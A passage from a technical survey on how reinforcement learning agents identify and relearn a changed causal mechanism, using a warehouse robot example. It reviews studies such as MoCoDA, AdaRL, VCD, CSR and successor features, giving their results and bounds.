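An agent may not have to relearn a changed mechanism if it has encountered the new version elsewhere. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) studies target systems composed of simple operations. When every operation also occurred somewhere in the source data, methods that reused them with 100 target examples had a loss 0.6 to 1.0 nats lower than a learner trained only on those examples or one trained on all the data pooled together. A reduction of 0.7 nats corresponds to doubling the probability of the right answer. When the last operation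 was missing from the source data, adaptation was slow. Similarly, a robot should adapt to an old battery faster if it has worked with one before than if it has only had new ones.

Average error is a poor test of whether an agent has relearned what changed. If one mechanism in 100 changes and the agent keeps its old model, it is still right about 99 per cent of its mechanisms but has learned nothing, and it will be stranded if the changed mechanism is its battery. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore measures errors on changed and unchanged mechanisms separately, and requires both to be zero after a small amount of new data.

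### Unchanged rules, unfamiliar inputs

The gradient argument assumes that training has fitted the unchanged modules perfectly, which can only be true for inputs that occurred in training. This assumption is unreliable for an agent that has seen only part of its world, but it was harmless in the experiments of Bengio and colleagues, where every value of the cause had nonzero probability from the start and training data were plentiful.

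Suppose the robot's load is recorded in kilograms instead of just as "crate" or "no crate", and that in training it carried only crates of up to 10 kg. In that range, each kilogram adds 0.1 percentage points to the drain per cell, so the robot uses 1 point per cell when empty and 2 with a 10 kg crate. Its model fits this perfectly with a straight line. Above 10 kg, however, the motor strains and each further kilogram adds 0.3 points.

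The warehouse then changes suppliers, and the new crates weigh 20 kg. Only the mechanism that determines which crates arrive has changed. The straight line predicts a drain of 3 points per cell, so the predicted use is 30 points on the way to the bench and 10 on the way back. The robot sets out with 45 points, but the true drain is 5 points per cell, so the battery is empty after nine cells, one short of the bench.

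The drain rule has not changed, and no amount of training with light crates would have helped. A model with the right formula for heavy loads would have predicted correctly, but nothing in the light-crate data favored that formula over a straight line.

If the robot stores mechanisms as tables instead of formulas, we can count the rows it has yet to learn. In the earlier example with ten values for each variable, two parents and five actions, the charge mechanism had 500 rows. If three of the ten load values are heavy ones that never occurred in training, 150 of those rows are empty. The shift has not changed the charge mechanism, but the robot may have to learn 30% of it for the first time. The data an agent needs after a shift therefore depends on how many mechanisms changed and how much of the unchanged ones it now needs but has never seen.

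Rare inputs cause a milder form of the same problem. If the robot carried heavy crates on ten of its 1,000 training trips, a probability it estimated from those ten trips could easily be off by 0.16. This error hardly matters while heavy crates make up one per cent of its work, but it matters much more if they come to make up half.

### New combinations of familiar inputs

Learning mechanisms separately has an advantage here, because each one needs data only on its own inputs. A state can be new even when each mechanism's inputs have all appeared before, which is why Kearns and Koller's algorithm could make predictions in states it had never visited.

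Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, worked out how much data this takes. Suppose there are $k$ mechanisms, each with $v$ possible outputs. If the data contain at least

$$n \ge \frac{C k^2 v \log(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples for every combination of each mechanism's inputs, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the whole model's error is at most $\epsilon$ in every state and for every action. Here $C$ is a constant, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee includes states that never occurred in the data. It also applies when the causal graph varies from one situation to another, provided that the model has the right graph for each.

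MoCoDA is a successor to CoDA, which recombines pieces of recorded transitions but can only copy pieces that share no inputs. MoCoDA generates new combinations of states and actions in which each mechanism's inputs look like those in the data, then uses a learned model to predict what happens next. An agent can train on these predicted transitions.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square arena diagonally, but its data covered only movement from left to right and from bottom to top along an L-shaped path. Pitis and colleagues compared a model that respected the local causal graph with an ordinary one that used all inputs for every prediction. The errors below are mean squared errors multiplied by 100:

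| Test data | Ordinary model | Locally factored model |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| New combinations of familiar inputs | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Random states and actions | 4.4 | 2.03 |

The ordinary model did better on familiar data, so testing only on that data would have favoured the wrong model. On new combinations, its error was almost seven times as large, while the factored model's error rose by less than half. Neither model did well on random states and actions, many of which involve inputs that are new to the mechanisms. With one standard learning algorithm, training on the recombined data cut the average trip from 40 steps to 21.

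The other experiment used a simulated robot arm that sweeps boxes across a table with a hook. In the recorded data, the arm swept exactly one of two boxes to the side, and the new task was to sweep both. An agent trained on the original data succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time. With recombined data that evenly covered the possible positions of the two boxes, it succeeded 84 per cent of the time. When an ordinary model generated those data instead, it succeeded only 26 per cent of the time. Each figure is an average over only three runs, but the differences are large.

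These results are good evidence for premise 4, but they depend on the researchers supplying the objects and the local causal graphs, and using knowledge of the new task to choose which box positions to emphasise. The rules of movement also stayed the same throughout, so the experiments show that mechanisms can be reused in new situations, but not that an agent can repair a mechanism that has changed.

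### When contact makes the inputs new

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current world models can do this without such help. Its benchmark trains a model on recordings of an expert pursuing one goal, then tests it on another goal in the same environment. For example, a model trained on recordings of an expert pushing a T-shaped block to a target has to plan a route that avoids the block. The physics stays the same and each position and action is familiar, but many combinations of them are rare or absent in the recordings.

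A model trained on expert recordings can learn to ignore the action it is given as input, because the expert tends to take the same action in the same situation. Suppose the warehouse robot always drives forward when it has a crate aboard at the charger. A model that ignores the command and predicts "one cell forward" will fit those recordings perfectly, but it will also predict forward movement when the command is to wait. Nam and colleagues found signs of this in trained models, whose predictions changed less in response to a different action where the expert's behaviour was most predictable.

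They also state conditions under which a model would pass their test. Within a given type of interaction, such as free movement or contact, each mechanism must depend on only a few variables, the model must have learned it correctly on its training inputs, and the new task must not take any of those inputs outside the training range. The total error is then at most

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \epsilon_K^2},$$

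where $\epsilon_i$ is the largest error of mechanism $i$ on its training inputs. With four mechanisms and an error of at most 0.01 in each, the total cannot exceed 0.02, however unusual the overall situation is.

To separate prediction from vision, the researchers gave some models the true state instead of images. The results for one of these, a transformer network, depended heavily on whether the new goal required contact with an object:

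| Original task | New goal | Contact needed | Success on original task | Success on new goal | Prediction error relative to original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move between two rooms | Follow a set route | No | 100% | 100% | 0.05 times |
| Push a block to a target | Avoid the block | No | 93% | 100% | 1.2 times |
| | Place it the other way round | Yes | 93% | 71% | 476 times |
| | Push it away from the target | Yes | 93% | 81% | 52 times |
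| Insert a peg | Avoid the peg | No | 74% | 92% | 1.5 times |
| | Extract the peg | Yes | 74% | 17% | 54 times |
| Move a cube | Move the gripper only | No | 30% | 95% | 14 times |
| | Grip the cube diagonally | Yes | 30% | 19% | 940 times |

The largest ratios are partly due to tiny errors on the original tasks. Moving freely may also be easier than pushing or gripping, so the success rates don't measure prediction alone. Still, the model had the same access to the true state in every row. It did at least as well as on the original task for all four goals without contact, and worse for all four with contact.

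These failures don't refute the conditions for success, because the benchmark checks only that each variable stays within its familiar range. That is enough for a mechanism with a single input, but the movement of a pushed block depends jointly on where the gripper touches it, at what angle, and in which direction it pushes. Each of these values can be familiar even when the combination is new, as with a diagonal grip on a cube. The models were also ordinary networks without separate mechanisms, so the failures do not show how a correctly factored model would have performed.

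Learning from images made transfer worse. One model that learned from pixels succeeded on 85 per cent of the original block-pushing tasks but only 27 per cent of those where it had to avoid the block. Models with access to the true state succeeded at avoiding the block almost every time. Familiar positions in new combinations can produce unfamiliar images, so a model may misjudge where objects are even before it predicts how they move.

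## How an agent finds the variables and locates the change

Before a robot that sees only camera images can relearn a single mechanism, it has to extract variables such as location and charge from the images and, when its trips start to go wrong, work out which variable's rule has changed. The second task depends on the first, because if the robot has instead learned the sum and difference of location and charge, a worn battery changes both rules and there is no single mechanism to relearn.

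### Why accurate prediction does not settle the variables

Hidden variables are identifiable if, with unlimited data, only one choice of variables fits, apart from harmless differences such as their order. Data from one unchanging environment generally fall short of this. Suppose that location $z_1$ and charge $z_2$, in suitable units, each keep their value from one step to the next, apart from independent bell-curve noise of the same size. Now define

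$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ also stay constant except for independent Gaussian noise of the same size. A model built on them therefore predicts every future image exactly as well as one built on location and charge, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two models.

Images make the problem harder because they depend on the variables nonlinearly. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1999 result that no method can recover the variables in the general nonlinear case, even when they have no causal links between them.

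Trained world models show the same problem. In one simulated environment, *I Act Therefore I Am* reports that a second network could reconstruct the true state from a model's internal code almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.989 out of 1. But the average correlation between each true variable and the component of the code that tracked it best was only 0.485, because the components mixed the variables together.

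### What sparse influences add

If actions or earlier states influence only a few variables each, a learner can find the variables by preferring the model with the fewest causal arrows. Lachapelle and colleagues call this mechanism sparsity. Suppose the robot has a command that plugs it in and raises its charge by 1. The command needs one arrow if the variables are location and charge, but two if they are $u$ and $v$, because it raises both $u$ and $v$ by 0.71.

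An agent can also use earlier states to find the right variables, without any actions. Suppose charge halves at every step while location keeps its value, so each variable depends only on its own past. The next value of $u$ is then $0.75u - 0.25v$ plus noise, and $v$ also depends on both, so the wrong variables, $u$ and $v$, need four arrows instead of two.

Differences between environments can also take the place of actions. The learner needs a label for the environment each recording comes from, but it doesn't need a list of the variables that differ, and several may differ at once.

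The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- Apart from bell-curve noise, each image is a smooth function of the hidden variables, and no two states produce the same image.
- Given earlier states and actions, the variables at any one step are independent of one another.
- The true causal graph is sparse, and the learner restricts its own graph accordingly.
- Actions or earlier states have "sufficient influence", which means that their effects vary enough to rule out coincidences.

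The warehouse robot could easily violate these conditions. If its camera does not show the battery meter, the image is the same at 20 and 80 per cent charge, so no method can recover the charge from a single image. A wheel slip that keeps the robot in place and wastes charge links location and charge within one step. And if a command always raised location and charge by the same amount, it would change $u$ but not $v$. The wrong variables would then need fewer arrows than the right ones, so a learner that preferred sparse graphs would choose the wrong ones.

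A sparse graph may not separate all the variables. If every command changed both location and charge, in varying proportions, $u$ and $v$ would need the same number of arrows from the commands as the true variables. Lachapelle and colleagues call this outcome partial disentanglement, and their theory uses the true graph to predict which variables may remain mixed. Their earlier 2022 version covered only graphs that separate every variable. Their experiments use synthetic data, so they test the theory's predictions more than its assumptions.

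When the graph separates every variable, the learner is guaranteed to recover them "up to permutation and element-wise transformation", meaning in an unknown order and each on an unknown scale. For example, its third component might be battery charge, with higher values meaning less charge. This doesn't matter when the battery wears out, because the wear still changes the rule for only one component. But a manager who wants the robot to keep 10 per cent of its charge in reserve has to find out which component is charge and how its values map to charge levels. A nonlinear scale can also turn a straight-line drain rule into a curve, which may affect how the model extrapolates to heavier crates.

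### Learning the variables from varied actions

*I Act Therefore I Am* gives conditions under which predicting the effects of actions is enough to recover the variables, without requiring each action to affect only a few of them. It studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), world models that predict an encoded summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself. An encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same encoding, so the training objective also rewards encodings that preserve information.

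With $d$ hidden variables, the theorem requires the image to determine the state and $2d + 1$ actions to have sufficiently different effects. For each variable, the proof uses the slope and curvature of the log transition probability, which depend on the mean and spread of the variable's next value if the noise is Gaussian. Across the $d$ variables, these two quantities give $2d$ numbers for each action. One action serves as a baseline, and if the other $2d$ actions' differences from it are linearly independent, the model's components match the true variables, again up to order and scale.

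The robot has four variables, so it would need nine such actions. But no command affects the floor's grip, so the two numbers for grip are the same for every action and the differences cannot be linearly independent. The theorem therefore does not apply to the robot, however many commands it has. This seriously limits partial relearning, because an agent cannot control many of the things that can change, such as floors and weather.

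In simulations that met the conditions, the average correlation between learned and true variables rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell from 0.96 to 0.53 as the researchers hid more of the observations. Finding the graph was harder than finding the variables. Even when the correlation was about 0.96, the best F1 score for the graph's arrows was about 0.70. The F1 score combines the share of true arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are real.

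The study's model, A-JEPA, was trained on Baxter, Kuka and WidowX arms before the test on unfamiliar robot arms mentioned at the start. On the new Franka and Sawyer arms, its $R^2$ for predictions 20 steps ahead stayed above 0.90, while two comparison models with the same encoder design and code size deteriorated much more. This is good evidence that the learned dynamics carry over to new bodies. But each model's predictions were scored against its own encoding of the later images, so the scores don't measure how accurately it tracked the arm's true position.

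*Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) describes another model, which doesn't need recordings to include the actions. It infers a separate hidden action for each part of a scene. When two agents in a simulated grid acted independently, the model gave each its own component. When they shared the same actions and the model had few components, it merged them into one. A robot that learned this way might well treat two things that had always moved together as one, even though it would need to distinguish them once they moved separately.

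### Keeping only what stays the same

An agent that has found its variables can discard those whose behaviour differs between environments. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) does this for environments in which every observation belongs to a single hidden state. If the variables are given, its algorithm selects those that predict the reward in the same way in all training environments. It then selects the variables that predict these, and continues until it has all the direct and indirect causes of the reward. For images, a second method trains a network to find features that meet a similar test.

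This approach suits changes that are irrelevant to the task, such as a new wall colour, and needs no data from the new environment. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested a recent example on versions of Cartpole with misleading features added. A policy that ignored those features by construction removed at least 99.8 per cent of the performance gap they caused.

A worn battery is different because charge is relevant and its rule has changed. If the training warehouses have batteries of different ages, the same charge and load lead to different drain in each, so charge fails the test. A robot without a charge variable could still fill up before every trip. That policy is worth 9 whether the battery is sound or drains twice as fast, so ignoring the wear loses at most one point of reward. But if the battery drains four times as fast, the round trip takes 120 percentage points of charge, and the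 robot gets stranded on the way back with a total reward of −41, which is worse than staying at the charger.

Huang and colleagues object more generally that the part training environments have in common may shrink as their number grows, so an agent that collects more experience can end up with fewer usable features. The part that varies can also contain information the agent needs.

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that removes arrows as well as variables. The method tests which current variables each variable's next value depends on and drops the rest from that variable's rule. It then keeps only the variables that the agent can change, directly or indirectly, and those that alter the effects of its actions. The warehouse robot would keep location, charge and load, which it can change, and floor grip, which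 affects its movement, but it could drop the time on the wall clock. In two simulated environments, the resulting models and policies generalised well to states not seen in training.

Many tasks involve only some of the things an agent can change, so *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that also learns the causes of the reward and keeps only what matters for the task. A robot told to drive to the bench would no longer track crates it has no reason to touch.

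Both methods start from given variables and learn one causal graph for all states. Pandaram and colleagues point out that researchers had often validated such sparse graphs only in controlled settings, for example with objects that cannot move. In the robotics benchmarks where they found no permanent gaps in the graph, every variable would count as a cause of the reward, leaving none to drop. Fewer arrows protect a model from misleading correlations in unfamiliar states, but not from a change in the drain rule itself.

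### Updating a few numbers

The alternative is to keep all the variables and update whatever has changed. AdaRL, the method of Huang and colleagues, does this with change factors, numbers that describe how environments differ. While training in several source environments, it learns which factor affects which variable. Its policy takes the factors as extra inputs, so a single network can represent different policies for light carts, heavy carts and so on. In a new environment, the agent estimates the factors from a small sample, keeps everything else fixed and applies the matching policy without further training.

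In Cartpole, the researchers collected 10,000 trials of 40 steps in each source environment and 50 samples in the new one. They compared AdaRL with CAVIA and PEARL, two methods that also adapt a small set of numbers but do not divide them by mechanism. They also tested a version of AdaRL without the causal graph. These are average scores over 30 runs with the true state as input:

| What changed | No adaptation | CAVIA | PEARL | AdaRL without graph | AdaRL | Trained entirely there |
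|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, within training range | 1,099 | 1,603 | 1,647 | 1,941 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| Gravity, outside it | 205 | 392 | 435 | 440 | 508 | 694 |
| Cart mass, within range | 749 | 2,140 | 1,784 | 1,946 | 2,260 | 2,678 |
| Cart mass, outside it | 371 | 973 | 794 | 875 | 1,002 | 1,406 |
| Both, within range | 365 | 1,013 | 1,261 | 1,157 | 1,428 | 1,984 |
| Both, outside it | 337 | 648 | 544 | 596 | 689 | 939 |

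AdaRL had the best average in every row. Even without the graph, it scored 77 to 217 per cent more than the fixed policy, which does not adapt, so most of its advantage did not come from the graph. The graph added another 14 to 23 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant when gravity was inside the training range. The main benefit seems to come from giving the policy information about the kind of environment it is in.

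AdaRL can adapt only to kinds of change that occurred in training, so a robot trained only with new batteries would have no factor for battery drain to estimate.

*Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends AdaRL to changes that happen while the agent is working. Its algorithm, FANS-RL, models how the change factors evolve, so the agent can learn, for example, that the wind rises and falls in a regular pattern. It keeps re-estimating the factors from recent experience, rather than from a fixed sample of the new conditions, while it continues to train its model and policy.

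The FANS-RL paper proves that if the agent can observe the true state, it can learn the causal graph among states, actions and rewards, and can identify which state variables can change. The agent can't fully recover how the hidden factors affect one another, and the proof no longer holds when it sees only pixels. For sudden changes, FANS-RL assumes that they occur at specified time steps and updates its factors only then, so a battery that fails without warning would violate this assumption.

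The experiments changed the wind, gravity and target speed for a running cheetah-like robot, the mass and target speed of a four-legged robot, and the goals of a robot arm. FANS-RL earned more reward than methods that put all changes into one shared code, and its lead grew as conditions changed faster. When the researchers removed parts of the algorithm one at a time, removing the division into separate factors hurt performance most. In the image-based task, in which an arm inserts a peg, FANS-RL's best average return was 18.0, compared with 12.5 for the next best method. But only the peg's target moved in that task, so the result covers a change in the reward but not in the physics.

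### Replacing a whole mechanism

AdaRL and FANS-RL adjust numbers inside fixed rules. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) introduced a method, VCD, that replaces entire rules and so comes closest to literal partial relearning. VCD learns a set of hidden variables from the observations, with a separate neural network for each variable's rule. For each environment, it also learns a switch for each variable. If the switch is on, the variable follows a new rule specific to that environment; otherwise it follows the rule that all environments share.

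In a new environment, VCD keeps the variables, the graph and the shared rules. It then looks for the switches and new rules that maximise

$$\text{fit to the new data} - \lambda \times \text{number of switches that are on},$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty chosen in advance. A new rule has to improve the fit by more than $\lambda$ to be worth switching on. The method assumes that a shift changes rules without adding arrows, that variables don't affect one another within a step, and that the observation function stays the same. A slipped camera would violate the last of these.

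Lei and colleagues tested VCD on four simulated particles that pull and push one another. They trained it on 2,000 recordings from an undisturbed environment and 2,000 from each of five altered ones, with changes such as a stronger spring or a heavier particle. In the new environment, one particle could no longer move freely. They tested the argument for partial relearning by comparing VCD with two versions of an established world model, one that started from its trained parameters and adjusted all of them, and one that learned the new dynamics from scratch.

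With few recordings, both versions of the established model overfitted, and VCD predicted much more accurately. When the observations were simple mixtures of the particles' positions, a single recording was enough for VCD to switch on only the correct rule. All the models improved with more data. The result supports the argument in a world of four particles, but the experiment had no rewards, so it does not show that the repaired model would lead to better actions.

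VCD uses one causal graph for every situation, which is a poor fit for objects that interact only on contact. *SPARTAN* (2024) instead uses a transformer with a penalty on attention between objects, so that the graph can change from moment to moment. Like VCD, it learns which parts of the dynamics an intervention has altered. It adapted to changed dynamics from a few examples significantly better than leading object-based world models. Pandaram and colleagues note that a method of this type requires tuning the strength of the penalty, and the right strength depends on how sparse the environment is.

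### Adding variables that were missing

None of these methods has an answer to the trolley that someone brings into the warehouse, because their variables are fixed after training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, deal with this case in an algorithm called CSR. In a new environment, the agent

1. re-estimates only its change factors and checks how well the model now predicts the next observation,
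2. adds new variables if the prediction error is still above a threshold, and trains mainly the parts of the model that involve them, and
3. removes variables that do not matter for the current task.

The threshold is the model's final error on the first task it learned. If the change factors suffice, the agent applies its existing policy with the new values, as in AdaRL. If the agent had to add variables, it also trains the policy further.

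The researchers tested CSR on a sequence of image-based Cartpole tasks. Learning the first task took 50,000 steps. The table shows average scores out of 500 on the later tasks and how much new data CSR needed. Dreamer is a widely used world-model agent without a causal graph.

| What changed | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR | New steps for CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart mass and gravity | 398 | 468 | 500 | 2,000 |
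| Friction, which also varied over time | 312 | 410 | 500 | 4,000 |
| New strengths of push became available | 356 | 408 | 500 | 10,000 |

AdaRL adapted to the first change with 4,000 steps but had a lower score, and it failed to adapt to the other two. CSR is therefore faster even without new variables, and the new variables account for much of its lead on the later tasks. The friction task was easier than it sounds because the researchers coloured the track to show where friction was high, a cue that a slippery warehouse floor would not provide. CSR also had the highest average scores on five Atari games, although in Pong it led Dreamer by only 19.6 to 18.0.

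An error threshold is a crude test for whether a variable is missing. Heavy dust on the lens would make images harder to predict, which could push the error above the threshold and cause the agent to add variables it doesn't need. A small obstacle far down the aisle affects few pixels, so the error might stay below the threshold even though the obstacle blocks the robot's way. Finding the best number of new variables is also slow, because CSR has to train a model for each number it tries.

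### What happens when an agent blames the wrong mechanism

A wrong diagnosis can stay hidden when the robot has the worn tyres from the first section, because it uses as much charge per trip as it would with a worn battery. If the robot blames the battery, it will still correctly predict that a round trip takes 60 points. It will charge up, deliver the crate and return safely, which will seem to confirm the diagnosis.

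Then a technician fits a new battery. The robot restores its old drain rule, sets out with 40 per cent and reaches the bench with an empty battery, for a total of −40. The robot had attributed the earlier change to the wrong part of its model, but its predictions on the familiar task were still perfect, so the mistake showed only when another part changed. If an agent has to make several repairs in sequence, accurate predictions after the first are poor evidence that it repaired the right mechanism.

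Recording the charge used per command would have separated the two causes. How quickly such data reveal a change depends on what the agent does. The crude meter from earlier shows high drain with probability 0.8 when the robot carries a crate and 0.2 when it drives empty. Once the battery is worn, these probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.4. Each reading then improves the fit of the new rule over the old one by an average of 0.037 nats (natural units of log-probability) with a crate and 0.105 without one. If switching on a new rule carries a penalty of 5 nats, the robot needs about 136 readings with a crate or 48 without one, even if it already knows the exact new rule.

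In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) trained agents to carry out such experiments deliberately. They give the example of an autopilot trained in many crosswinds whose aircraft then loses an engine. Because the autopilot has learned to attribute disturbances only to wind, it may treat the engine failure as wind and send more fuel to the engines, which could be disastrous. A good pilot would instead turn the aircraft from side to side and notice how poorly it responds.

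Their method first finds the training environments that look most like the new one. If a robot hand fails to lift a block, for example, these are the environments with heavy blocks. The method then searches for a sequence of actions that makes the new environment behave as differently as possible from them. If the new environment still behaves like them, the block is probably just heavy. If it behaves clearly differently, something that was constant throughout training has changed, such as the condition of a motor.

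Some of the experiments the agents discovered are easy to interpret. The agents let themselves fall to measure gravity regardless of their mass, used their bodies as sails to detect wind, and did headstands to test their weight without relying on friction. The robot hand raised no false alarms in the reported tests and always detected a change in how often its sensors updated. Small changes were harder to detect, and two of three simulated walking and running robots were poor at detecting that their bodies had become 20 per cent lighter or heavier. A 5 per cent error was enough to strand the warehouse robot.

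Sontakke and colleagues sensibly suggest that an agent could hand control to a person when it detects an unfamiliar kind of change. But their method gives only a yes-or-no answer, so to repair its own model, the agent still has to find the mechanism responsible.

An agent can also find what changed without learning how it changed. Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, trained a model to predict which boxes on a table would move when a simulated robot pushed them, and by how much. A "change" here is a movement within one step, not a new mechanism, but the task also has two parts, finding what changes and predicting how. When the model predicted that a box would move, it was right 92 to 97 per cent of the time. Its predictions of the movement were hardly better than assuming that nothing moved, with an average error of 0.466 against 0.470 in scenes with eight boxes. Telling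 the model exactly which boxes would move barely improved these predictions.

In the 2026 talk, Wang still listed reusable dynamics and efficient continual learning among the open problems. One proposal is for an agent to identify the type of each object in a new environment, reuse the rules it has learned for that type, and notice when an object belongs to no type it knows.

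## What shared mechanisms guarantee about the policy

An agent that has found and relearned the changed mechanism still has to choose actions. The sixth premise was that a corrected model yields a good policy. A policy generally doesn't divide into parts the way a model does, so a small correction to the model can require a large change in behaviour.

### One change, two routes

Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the bench by two routes and can't turn back once it has set out. A delivery adds 10 to the reward, each minute subtracts 1, and getting stranded makes the total reward −20. The battery holds 5 units of charge. The short route takes 5 minutes and uses 4 units, and the long one takes 8 minutes and uses 2 units.

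| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Sound battery | Uses 4 units: 10 − 5 = 5 | Uses 2 units: 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Drain doubled | Needs 8 units: stranded, −20 | Uses 4 units: 10 − 8 = 2 |

Only one mechanism has changed, but the best route has flipped. A robot that keeps its old policy gets −20 instead of 2.

The change also affects decisions that have nothing to do with the battery. Suppose the robot first spends three minutes preparing the crate while it is still plugged in, and can refuse the job at the outset for a reward of 0. The Bellman equation gives the best achievable value of each state in terms of the states that can follow it:

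$$V(s) = \max_a \Bigl[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Bigr].$$

With a discount factor of 1, each minute of preparation is worth −1 plus the value of the next state. From the fork back to the start of the job, the values are 5, 4, 3 and 2 with a sound battery, and 2, 1, 0 and −1 with a worn one. The robot should therefore accept the job when the battery is sound and refuse it when the battery is worn. The rewards and transitions during preparation are the same in both cases, but under the equation, a change in one state's value also changes the value of every earlier state whose best course leads there.

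A robot with a world model can calculate the new values by planning, without collecting more data. Relearning only part of the model therefore reduces the data the robot needs, but it may still have to recompute every value and change its action in many states.

### Values that do not divide

Even in trivial factored MDPs, dividing the transitions and rewards into separate parts does not guarantee that the value function keeps that structure, according to *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011), which credits the point to a 1999 paper by Koller and Parr. Planning would be easier if the value function did divide this way, because a worn battery would then alter only the part for charge.

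With a sound battery, arriving at the fork with 5 units of charge instead of 3 is worth 3 points, because it makes the short route possible. When the robot is one minute and one unit away from the bench, the value is 9 with either 5 or 3 units, so the extra charge adds nothing. The value therefore can't be a function of location plus a function of charge, because extra charge would then be worth the same everywhere.

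Values can also spread across variables when the agent has no choice to make. In a running example from Guestrin and colleagues, an administrator of a ring of computers earns money for each one that works. A working machine keeps working for another step with probability 0.95 if the machine before it in the ring works, and 0.475 if that one has failed. A failed machine recovers by itself with probability 0.0475 in the first case and 0.0238 in the second.

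Suppose machines 2 and 3 both work. Machine 3's chance of working after one step is 0.95, whatever the state of machine 1. After two steps, it is 0.88 if machine 1 works now and 0.67 if machine 1 has failed, because the failure may cause machine 2 to fail in the meantime. With each further step, machine 3's chance of working depends on one more machine, until its expected income depends on the whole ring. The administrator can also reboot only one machine per step, so rebooting one delays any reboot the others need.

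Guestrin and colleagues therefore approximate the value function by a weighted sum of functions that each involve only a few variables. If their planning algorithm settles on a policy, that policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\beta$ is the largest amount by which the approximate values violate the Bellman equation for that policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is at most 1.8. The algorithm reports $\beta$ once it has finished, but nothing ensures in advance that it will be small. The method handled problems with more than $10^{40}$ states.

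When is a sum exact? Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, answer this for systems of several agents that each earn their own rewards. With two agents, A and B, each can have a value function of its own, whatever the rewards, if and only if the joint transition matrix is a weighted sum of matrices in which the agents move independently:

$$P_{AB} = \sum_j x_j\, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1.$$

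Here $\otimes$ combines two separate transition matrices into one for the pair. Two robots that both slow down whenever the power dips can meet this condition, because the dip is a chance event they share. The condition fails for two robots in a narrow aisle, because one robot's next position depends on where the other is now. The matrix also includes the policy, so a rule that makes one robot wait for the other breaks the condition even if the robots could never collide.

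If the condition fails, the error of using a sum is at most proportional to the distance from the nearest matrix that satisfies it. For $N$ agents under an index policy, which ranks agents by a score and acts on the highest, Chen and Peng prove that the error grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$. If the total value grows in proportion to $N$, going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes the bound on the relative error ten times smaller. This result is more encouraging for large fleets of similar robots than for one robot whose charge and location jointly determine whether it gets home.

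### When only the reward changes

An agent can update its values cheaply if the dynamics stay the same and only the reward changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi \cdot w$. The value of an action under a policy $\pi$ then splits in the same way,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w,$$

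where the successor features $\psi^\pi$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent expects to accumulate under $\pi$.

For the robot, the features could be deliveries, minutes and units of charge, with weights of 10, −1 and 0. Suppose the manager halves the cost of a minute and starts charging 1 for each unit of electricity:

| | Deliveries | Minutes | Charge | Old value | New value |
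|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Long route | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The best route switches again, but this time the robot can identify it without driving either route. It only has to learn the new weights, which it can do by ordinary regression on the rewards it observes.

A worn battery has the opposite effect. The weights stay the same, but the short route no longer ends in a delivery and the long one uses 4 units of charge. Successor features obey their own Bellman equation, so these changes spread back to earlier states as the values did. Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent with this representation needs to relearn only the relevant module when either the dynamics or the reward changes. However, the dynamics module combines every transition mechanism with the policy, so this division is much coarser than partial relearning needs.

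Because successor features belong to a particular policy, they do not directly reveal the best policy for a new reward. Barreto and colleagues have the agent store several policies and choose, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. If the values are exact, the result is at least as good as every stored policy. If the values may be off by up to $\epsilon$, the loss compared with the best policy for the new weights $w$ is at most

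$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Bigr),$$

where $w_j$ are the weights of earlier tasks and $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$, exact values and an earlier task at a distance of 0.1, the agent loses at most 2 before it has learned anything more about the new task.

In one experiment with successor features, an agent collected objects in a four-room building. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The average return was more than double that of a method that reused old policies, which was about twice as good as plain Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on four of twelve target positions also improved on the other eight. These are good results for transfer between rewards, but the dynamics were the same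 in every task.

### From model errors to lost reward

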